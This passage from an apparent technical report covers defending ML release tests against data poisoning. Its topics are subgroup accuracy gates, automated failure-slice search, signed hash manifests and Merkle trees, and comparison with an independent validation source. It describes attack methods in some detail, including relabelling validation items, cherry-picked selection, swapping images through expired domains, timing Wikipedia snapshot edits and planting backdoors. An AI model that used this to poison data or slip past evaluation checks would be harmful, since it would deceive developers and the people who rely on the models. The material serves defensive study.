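if the tests are independent. Overlapping subgroups share items, so their false alarms tend to occur together and the chance is somewhat lower.

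The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the fifty subgroups then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. But the gate also misses more real failures. For example, in a subgroup of 200 items with a threshold of 90% and a true accuracy of 85%, the uncorrected gate blocks the model if it makes at least 28 errors, which happens about 68% of the time. The corrected gate blocks it only if it makes at least 35 errors, which happens about 19% of the time. The developer would need roughly 500 items in the subgroup to restore the original detection rate. The gate would catch a failure as severe as the one in G with or without the correction.

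The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) describes as a standard method for multiple tests, is less strict when several subgroups fail together. It ranks the subgroups by the strength of the evidence against them and relaxes the cut-off with each rank, from 0.1% for the first to 5% for the fiftieth. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups, which helps a team decide what to repair. It does little to detect a single poisoned subgroup, which usually still has to meet the 0.1% cut-off.

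Where a failure could injure someone, it seems better to require evidence that the model meets the threshold for each subgroup, provided that the thresholds are low enough and the subgroups large enough for a sound model to pass.

### Choosing which subgroups to name

Developers can start with the attributes they already record, such as region, device type, age and sex. Checking each attribute separately can miss a failure in a combination of attributes. Suppose a model is 98% accurate for young city residents and older rural residents, but 82% accurate for older city residents and young rural residents. If these four groups are the same size, the model is 90% accurate for young people, older people, city residents and rural residents. With enough test items, it would pass an 88% threshold on each of these single-attribute checks. Kearns and colleagues named this kind of problem "fairness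 gerrymandering" in 2018.

The number of possible subgroups grows quickly as features are combined. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) formed 4,338 subgroups of lower-income people in the Adult census data by combining up to three features, while the test set had only 7,692 records. If each subgroup had its own gate, a Bonferroni correction that kept the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would allow each gate a rate of only about one in 87,000. A workable list has to be much shorter, so it makes sense to begin with the subgroups where a failure would do the most harm.

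If the list of gated subgroups is short, an attacker who knows it can target a subgroup that isn't on it. Gates still limit how much damage can stay hidden, because an unlisted subgroup often lies inside a larger listed one. If the attacker lowers accuracy by 55 points for 50 of the 10,000 items, the overall score falls by less than 0.3 points, but the score for a gated subgroup of 500 that contains all 50 falls by 5.5 points. The developer can also keep part of the list secret or change it between releases. These measures work less well against attacks on clusters, like those of Jagielski and colleagues, because such attacks may do only a little damage to each gated subgroup.

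A developer may also have no record of a sensitive attribute such as race or disability. The developer can recruit people who agree to supply this information for testing, and have an outside auditor hold it and return only the result. Another option is to estimate the attribute from other data. If 80% of the people assigned to G by the estimate really belong there, and the estimate's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model's accuracy in the estimated group would be about 51% instead of 40%, which is still low enough to block the release. A smaller failure would be easier to miss, since a ten-point gap would shrink to eight.

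### Searching for failing subgroups automatically

Software can search for failing subgroups that nobody has named. Slice Finder, which Chung and colleagues published in 2019, searches data in tables for combinations of features with high error rates. *Measurement Under Selection* notes that Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, a method in which each test uses up part of an allowance for false alarms and each discovery restores some of it.

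Photographs have no columns to combine, so a search has to start by working out which images are alike. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this for photographs with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar numbers. Domino then sorts the images into groups by maximising

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

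$S_j$ is group $j$, $z_i$ is the list of numbers for image $i$, $y_i$ is its true label, and $\hat y_i$ is the tested model's answer. Raising $\gamma$ favours groups whose members share the same kind of error, such as images of empty sky that the model labelled as birds. Finally, Domino compares each group with thousands of phrases and describes it with the closest one.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known failing subgroups from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some subgroups were rare in the training data, and some had many wrong labels. In other cases, the label was correlated with a misleading clue, as pneumothorax is with a chest drain. Domino, their method for finding such subgroups, found 36% of them, while earlier methods found at most 23%. In the photograph cases with misleading clues, Domino's grouping step did worse than a naive method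 that sorts items by their true label and the model's answer.

The experiments in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) come closer to a poisoning attack, because the experimenters planted each failure by mislabelling a subgroup's training images. They used simple artificial images, then photographs from COCO, a public dataset. In one case, the model had to detect animals, and the experimenters planted failures on images of zebras and elephants with people. The table shows the share of planted failures that four search methods found.

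| Method | Artificial images | COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

All four did worse on the photographs, even though the scoring there was more lenient. They also found fewer failures when a model had several, and on the photographs they did worse when the subgroup was more specific. An attacker could exploit both weaknesses. But planting a failure doesn't always work, since only 65 of the 90 COCO models in the main comparison learned all of their intended failures.

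Newer papers report better precision at ten, which is the share of the ten items most typical of a discovered group that belong to the planted one. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links each image to its nearest neighbours and looks for a tightly linked group on which the model does badly. On test cases from the Domino project, its average precision at ten ranged from 47% to 61% across the three kinds of failure, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to object detection, where a model has to locate each object in a picture.

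*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports precision between 78% and 100% on four datasets. The method requires a model that first predicts named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then bases its answer on them. In these tests, the concept labels included the attributes that defined the planted failures. A developer with such labels could have put gates on those attributes directly, although the search would still help show which combinations matter. *HiBug2* (2025) generates a list of visual attributes before it searches their combinations, so it doesn't need people to supply the labels, but its precision in the *CB-SLICE* tests was between 20% and 60%.

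Someone still has to turn a discovered group into a rule for sorting new items. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) studied how people interpret these groups and found that different users formed different hypotheses about the same group. A description could also fit most of the images in a group even though the model didn't do badly on all images that fit the description.

The developer should then test the named subgroup on fresh items, because a search through enough groups will find a bad score by chance. If a model is 94% accurate on every kind of input and someone divides 10,000 items at random into 100 groups, the worst group will typically score only 87% or 88%. *Chiseling* (2025) describes the basic remedy of searching one part of the data and testing on the other. This requires very few assumptions, but *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*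 (2026) notes that the smaller samples make real effects easier to miss.

Searches like this can add useful gates, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that Domino could give developers a false sense of security.

### Predicting where poisoning would be easiest

Developers could also try gating the subgroups that are easiest to poison. Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 of their Adult subgroups, adding poisoned training records until a linear classifier got at least half of the subgroup wrong. They excluded the other 1,602 because the classifier already failed on them without poison. The number of records needed varied widely. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an earlier article by the same team, reports that attacking people who had never married took 1,490 poisoned records, while attacking divorced craft-repair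 workers took 281.

Neither the size of a subgroup nor the clean model's accuracy in it was strongly correlated with the difficulty of the attack. The best predictor was the loss difference:

$$\Delta_G=\min_{h:\,\mathrm{err}_G(h)\ge 1/2}L(h;S_c)-L(h_c;S_c).$$

$S_c$ is the clean training data, $h_c$ is the model trained on it, and $L$ is the loss on that data. The minimum is over models $h$ that get at least half of the subgroup wrong, and Rose and colleagues approximated it by training candidate models on flipped labels. If $\Delta_G$ is small, a model can fail on the subgroup and still fit the rest of the data well, so the clean records do little to prevent the attack. The overall score is then also unlikely to reveal the failure, so such a subgroup is a strong candidate for its own gate.

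The developer can calculate the loss difference without running an attack, but has to specify the subgroup first, train several models for it and have clean training data. A subgroup's description is a poor guide to how many poisoned records an attack on it needs. Rose and colleagues compared two similarly sized subgroups of women in clerical jobs, one recorded as "unmarried" and the other as "not in family". The clean model classified both perfectly, but the attack needed about 310 poisoned records for the first and 1,100 for the second. These experiments used only linear classifiers, so the loss difference may be less reliable for neural networks.

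Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to predict which individual test images are easy to attack by poisoning a neural network's training data. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 data 100 times, with 40 passes through the data each time, and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly during training. They expected the images it classified correctly less often to be easier to attack. Their main attack made faint changes to 1% of the training images and left the labels correct. Among pictures of planes, it succeeded 94% of the time against the 50 images the clean network had classified correctly least often, and 47% of the time against the 50 it had classified correctly most often.

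The prediction was much weaker away from these extremes. For 200 randomly chosen images from one class, the correlation between an image's record and the attack's success was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for a second attack. On TinyImageNet, the images with the worst records were the hardest to poison in three of four tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned too little from the 500 training images in each class for the images' records to be informative.

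Xu and colleagues recommend extra protection for the most vulnerable images, such as manual inspection. A subgroup gate can't protect individual images, because one wrong answer hardly changes the subgroup's score. A developer could put all the images with poor records into one subgroup and gate that, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this. The gate's threshold would also have to be low, because a clean model already gets many of these images wrong.

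Xu and colleagues exclude backdoors because the difficulty of planting one depends largely on the trigger. Backdoors are also the hardest case for subgroup gates, because a clean validation set has no items with the trigger. If a team suspects a type of trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign, it can photograph signs with many different stickers and set a threshold for that subgroup. The script should also block the release when a named subgroup is empty, or it may treat the missing score as a pass.

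Gates on ordinary subgroups may still detect a backdoor's side effects, such as the extra errors on speed-limit signs in Gu and colleagues' experiment. If there are no side effects and nobody guesses the trigger, subgroup gates won't reveal the backdoor, and the developer has to examine the model itself or control its training.

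## Two independent validation sources with provenance hashes

A subgroup gate works only if the subgroup's records and labels are sound. In the 10,000-item example, an attacker who relabels 100 of the model's errors in G raises its score there from 80 to 180 out of 200. The lower end of the confidence interval is then 85.8%, just above the 85% threshold, so the model ships. A developer can keep a cryptographic record of the validation set to expose later changes. The developer can also score the model on another set that the attacker is unlikely to have reached.

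### Hashes, manifests, Merkle trees and logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single label gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so anyone who has the original hash can check whether a file has changed.

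The hash is useless if the attacker can replace it along with the file. Developers therefore put it in a manifest, a small file that also records who collected and labelled the data, when, and which dataset it came from. The person responsible signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for an altered manifest.

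One hash for the whole file reveals that something has changed but not what. A Merkle tree also helps to locate the change. It starts with a hash of each record and its label, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

$$h_i=H(x_i,y_i),\qquad h_{\text{parent}}=H(h_{\text{left}},h_{\text{right}}).$$

$H$ is the hash function, $x_i$ is a record and $y_i$ is its label. For 10,000 records, the pairing takes 14 rounds. Changing any label changes the root, and a developer who has kept the individual hashes can find which 100 records the attacker relabelled. An auditor can confirm that one record belongs to the set using at most 14 other hashes, without seeing the other 9,999 records. The individual hashes should stay private, because someone who has an input and knows the possible labels could hash the input with each label to find the correct one. *Poisoned Acoustics*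 (2026) proposes a tree of this kind for training data.

The root or the manifest can go into an append-only log, which accepts new entries and shows whether anyone has changed or deleted old ones. The log also preserves the order of entries, whereas the date on a signature may come from a clock that an attacker has set wrong. If the log shows that the developer recorded the validation set before training the model, nobody can have tailored the set to the finished model's errors, which is what Tao and colleagues did in their experiments.

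### From acceptance to the release test

A developer could combine these tools as follows:

1. When reviewers accept the validation set, a data custodian outside the training team hashes every record with its label and computes the root.
2. The custodian writes the root into a manifest, along with the data's origin and the number of records in each subgroup, and signs it.
3. The custodian puts the manifest in an append-only log that the training team can read but not write to, and keeps a backup of the data.
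4. Before each test, the gate checks the signature and recomputes the root from the records it is about to use. It blocks the release if the roots differ.
5. The gate logs the score with the hashes of the model, the scoring script and the file that contains the thresholds.

Step 4 needs very little computing time. The 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 take up about 31 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in less than a second.

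An intruder might still swap the file between the check and the test. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes a way to prevent this for organisations that hold different parts of the same records and run a model together. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor isolated from the rest of the computer. It recomputes the hash there every time it loads data, so the party that supplies the data can't interfere with the check.

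The gate should also check the data in the form the model receives, because a script that resizes or crops images could alter them after the originals pass the check. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) recommends hashing the rendered images as well as the selected scans. The audit found honest mistakes that such checks could expose. For example, someone had corrected a source file, but the public archive, tables and figures kept the old version.

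### What a matching hash proves

A matching root shows that the records and labels haven't changed since the custodian signed them, but not that they were correct. *Arya Forge* (2026), which describes a release system for financial training data, gives the same warning about its own hashes. If a labelling company corrupted the validation set before delivery, the custodian would sign the corrupted labels and every later check would succeed.

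Signing still limits what an attacker can do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes signing each data-label pair. An attacker can then affect only new data, and the developer can return to an earlier version known to be good. Having several people label each item also makes new labels harder to corrupt.

A matching root also doesn't show that the scoring script scores accurately. A hash of the script would expose an edit made after approval, such as the one that skips one failure in ten. But if the script already contained that line when the reviewers approved it, the hash would still match.

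A zero-knowledge proof offers stronger protection. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing all the data they used. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains how this works for a test score. The developer publishes a hash of the model. The proof then shows that the model with that hash, run on the declared test set, produced the reported score. A script that skipped some failures couldn't produce a valid proof, provided the proof uses the correct formula for the score.

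These proofs are slow to produce. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), they still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. The paper describes an alternative that needs less computation, called an attestable audit, which runs the whole test inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware then signs a statement of which model and test conditions it used. The buyer has to trust the hardware, and neither method shows that the test labels are correct.

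### Existing systems and their costs

In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) adapted a Microsoft system for authenticating news photographs and videos. Their version, VAMP, creates signed manifests for datasets, software and models and records them in an append-only ledger. A manifest can contain one hash for a small dataset or a separate hash for each part of a large one. A new model's manifest can also point to the manifests of the data and models it was built from.

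VAMP covers validation, test and evaluation data as well as training data. Stokes and colleagues treat the check on evaluation data as optional, but it is essential for a release test. They also claim that authenticating the hashes of the data, software and model assures the system's integrity. That claim is too strong, because the data may already have been corrupt when it was signed. They built VAMP as a web service but report no overhead measurements of their own and no experiment in which someone attacks it.

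Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs developed Atlas, which is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS. A program runs alongside each stage of development and hashes all of that stage's inputs and outputs. Trusted execution environments protect the work, and an append-only log built as a Merkle tree stores the signed records. Before a stage uses a dataset or model, Atlas compares its hash with the known good value and traces its history as far back as the checker requires.

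In preliminary tests on two language models, Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. These figures don't isolate the overhead of protecting a validation set, and the security analysis includes only arguments, with no staged attack. Atlas also assumes that the log's operators and the people who check the records are honest. An insider who could change the known good values could therefore get a tampered validation set accepted.

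The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets standards for tracing digital media. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends a separate manifest file when a dataset can't contain its own. The manifest can list a hash for each of the training, test and evaluation sets. The guidance gives no measured costs, and its dataset example has only one video in each set. One of its model examples names SHA-1, an older hash function. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017, so developers should use SHA-256 instead.

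C2PA also claims that statistical analysis of the three sets can prove that nobody cherry-picked the records. Fukuchi and colleagues designed stealthily biased sampling to pass this kind of analysis, so passing it isn't proof. Recording the selection process would be more useful. The custodian could sign the whole pool first and then draw the validation set using a random number that nobody in the company can choose. An auditor could repeat the draw and check that it produces the same records.

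### Validators that prove which data they used

The closest existing experiment to a test with several validation sources is *SeCTIS* (Arikkat, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a system in which organisations train a shared model to recognise types of network traffic, each using its own private data. In every round, randomly chosen members act as validators and test everybody's models. Each validator must supply a zero-knowledge proof that contains hashes of its test data and of the model. The hashes show that the validator used the same items in the same order for every model.

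Arikkat and colleagues tried to cheat the system by changing the test data, the model, the reported output and the proof itself, and it rejected all four attempts. On a laptop, producing a proof took 83 seconds and checking it took 12, while a validator's whole round took about 95 seconds without proofs. A validator needs a proof for each model it tests, so producing proofs for ten models one after another would add about 14 minutes. The network was tiny, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons.

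They also tested what happens when three of the ten validators collude with organisations whose training labels are wrong. The honest majority still gave those organisations' models low scores. This seems encouraging for the use of several sources, but the scores don't measure accuracy. Validator $j$ rates model $i$ by how far its answers are from those of the other models:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{|TS_j|}\sum_{d\in TS_j}\lVert p_i(d)-c(d)\rVert.$$

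$TS_j$ is the validator's test set, $p_i(d)$ is the model's list of probabilities for item $d$, and $c(d)$ is the centre of all the models' answers. A model with a lower $P_{ij}$ is trusted more. The formula contains no labels, so a colluding validator can't change the score by mislabelling its test data. If most of the models failed in the same subgroup, their answers would agree and they would be highly trusted.

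The colluding validators in this experiment held data with wrong labels, so the experiment was not a hard test of the system. Arikkat and colleagues also took all the data from one public dataset, which they divided evenly. The experiment shows that a validator can prove which data it used, but not that separately collected validation sets would expose a bad set.

### Harmless changes that fail the check

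A hash check detects any change, including an innocent one. This is a particular problem for datasets of links to images on other people's websites. An attacker can buy a website's expired domain and replace the images after the dataset's creators have checked them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that $1,000 could buy control of enough images to successfully attack a model trained on 400 million images.

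They recommend publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image with its link, so that anyone who downloads the dataset can discard images that have changed. They tested this by comparing a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with what was online in 2023. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, for example because a website had resized them or saved them in another format. The check would therefore reject 62% of the images that were still available.

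A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashing wouldn't meaningfully prevent the attack. It would work even worse for a validation set, because hypocritical examples differ from the originals by only a few steps in each colour value.

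This study concerns training data, but discarding changed images could also distort a validation set. If websites in one region resize their photographs more often, the check will remove more images from that region. A developer can avoid this problem by hashing a stored copy of the validation images, if the law and the images' licences allow it. A mismatch would then suggest a fault or an intrusion, since nobody should be resizing the stored files.

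Published hashes help only if someone checks them. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the datasets they examined included cryptographic hashes. Of the six most popular download scripts for each of those two, only one verified them.

### Comparing scores from two sources

Hashes can't correct a validation set that was wrong when the custodian signed it, so in dual-source validation the developer scores the model on two sets that different people have collected, labelled and stored. Separate collection protects against doctored images and biased selection, and separate labelling protects against a dishonest labelling company or a faulty automatic routine. With separate storage, one stolen password shouldn't give access to both sets, provided no administrator has write access to both.

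The developer then tests whether the two scores differ by more than chance. If the model scores $\hat a_1$ on $n_1$ items from the main set and $\hat a_2$ on $n_2$ items from the other source, a standard test calculates

$$z=\frac{\hat a_1-\hat a_2}{\sqrt{\bar a(1-\bar a)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the accuracy on all the items together. If the true accuracies are the same, $z$ will exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time.

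Suppose the other source contains 1,000 random records, 20 of which belong to G. Overall accuracy is 95.4% on the tampered main set and should be about 94.4% on the clean source. This difference gives a $z$ of only about 1.4, which could easily be chance. In G, the model gets 180 of 200 records right on the tampered set but should get about 8 of 20 right on the clean source, which gives a $z$ of about 6. Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small samples, gives a probability of less than one in a million for such a low result by chance.

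The model is also very unlikely to do well on the clean items by luck. With a true accuracy of 40%, it would get 18 or more of the 20 right about 5 times in a million.

Twenty items are enough here because the tampering hides a very large failure. If the model's true accuracy in G were 75%, the attacker would have to alter only 30 records to reach 180 out of 200, and the tampering would be harder to detect. The table is based on a rule that raises an alarm when the model gets too few clean items right. If the model's true accuracy in G were 90%, this rule would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time.

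| Clean items from G | Alarm if the model gets | Chance of an alarm at 40% true accuracy | Chance of an alarm at 75% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 or fewer right | over 99% | 38% |
| 50 | 39 or fewer right | over 99% | 74% |
| 100 | 82 or fewer right | over 99% | 96% |

A small source like this can contradict the main set but can't replace it, because its scores are too imprecise. The developer also has to correct for the number of comparisons, as with subgroup gates.

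### Honest sources that disagree

Two validation sources can give different scores even if neither has been poisoned. One may contain harder cases, newer data or a different mix of customers. Its labellers may have followed different rules or made more mistakes. Repeated use of the main set may also have inflated the model's score on it.

With large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. A gap between 95.4% and 94.4% gives a $z$ of about 3.2 if each source has 10,000 items. The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a gap matters, perhaps by measuring the gap for several earlier models.

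An older model can also help explain a disagreement between the two sources. If it shows the same gap as the new model, the sources probably differ in difficulty or labelling. If the attacker has changed 100 labels in G to match the new model's mistakes, an older model that gives the true answers will be marked wrong on all 100. The older model will then score lower in G on the main set than on the clean source, while the new model will score higher, which would be hard to explain as a difference in difficulty.

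The comparison can't show which source is wrong. Someone who corrupts either one could also block a good model by creating a disagreement. The safest response is to delay the release while new labellers check a sample from both sources without seeing the existing labels. A third source could help identify the wrong one, but would add to the cost.

### Shared data that defeats independence

Sources with different names and owners may have the same origin. Many datasets use Wikipedia and take its text from official snapshots instead of the live site. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict when each article would enter a snapshot, usually to within half an hour, and make a malicious edit just before. Even if a volunteer reversed the edit a few minutes later, it would stay in the snapshot permanently. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker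 could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if no other obstacle, such as a limit on the number of edits, prevented it.

If two teams built validation sets from the same snapshot, both sets could contain the same false statement, and their hashes would still match and their scores would agree. Two labelling companies could also use the same automatic tool, or copy labels from the same older benchmark.

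A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker corrupts each source separately, and $c$ the chance that the attacker corrupts something they share. The chance that both are corrupt is

$$c+(1-c)\,q^2.$$

If $q$ is 10% and the sources share no data, the chance is 1%. If $c$ is 5%, it rises to about 6%, nearly all of it from the shared data. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest that a developer should trace each source's origin before paying for more records. The manifests can help because they list the datasets each source came from, but they won't reveal a shared origin that somebody has left out.

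### Cost and evidence

Most of the extra work is in collecting and labelling the additional data. At the two seconds per label that Renggli and colleagues assume, labelling 1,000 random records would take about 33 minutes and yield about 20 from G. Getting 100 from G would take 5,000 random records and nearly three hours. That is manageable for a simple task such as spotting spam, but for chest X-rays, each label might need a radiologist, and finding patients from a separate hospital could take months. Deliberately collecting extra records from G would reduce the work, as long as the collectors don't rely on the main source to find them.

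A limited search found no experiment that tested dual-source validation and provenance hashes together against an attack on a release test. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a related design, in which a gate checks signed claims about a model before admitting it. It only proposes an evaluation, which would measure how many steps of an attack the gate's rules detect and how much delay they add. The combination is therefore a reasoned but unproven design. The mathematics of hashing and the test for comparing two scores are well established, but it is unknown how often real companies could obtain independent sources and how many false alarms those sources would cause.

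### The example with all three controls

If nobody has tampered with the validation set, the model scores 80 out of 200 in G and the subgroup gate blocks it. The hash matches and the other source gives a similar score, so both of those checks pass.

If an intruder relabels 100 items after the custodian has signed the set, the model passes the subgroup gate with 180 out of 200, but the recomputed root no longer matches the signed one, and the release stops. If that check failed, for example because the intruder had also stolen the custodian's key, the model's score of about 8 out of 20 on the clean source would still reveal the tampering.

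The table shows how each control would deal with these and other attacks. "Catches" in the last column means the two scores differ by more than chance would explain.

| Attack or fault | Subgroup gate | Hash check | Comparison with the other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails in G and nobody has tampered | Catches | Misses | Misses |
| An intruder relabels G's items after signing | Misses | Catches | Catches |
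| A labelling company corrupts G's labels before signing | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| An insider selects only items in G that the model gets right, before signing | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| The same false labels reach both sources | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Someone edits the script to count G's errors as right | Misses | Catches if it covers the script | Catches if a separate script scores that source |
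| Poisoned training data causes a failure in a small subgroup that nobody has listed | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| The model has a backdoor and no test item contains the trigger | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The entries for the other source assume that it has enough items from G and that the attacker hasn't reached it. The hash check could also catch the insider's biased selection if the custodian had signed the whole pool and recorded a random draw that an auditor could repeat.

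A second, untampered source wouldn't reveal the backdoor or the failure in the unlisted subgroup, because the model would get the same good average score on it as on the main set.
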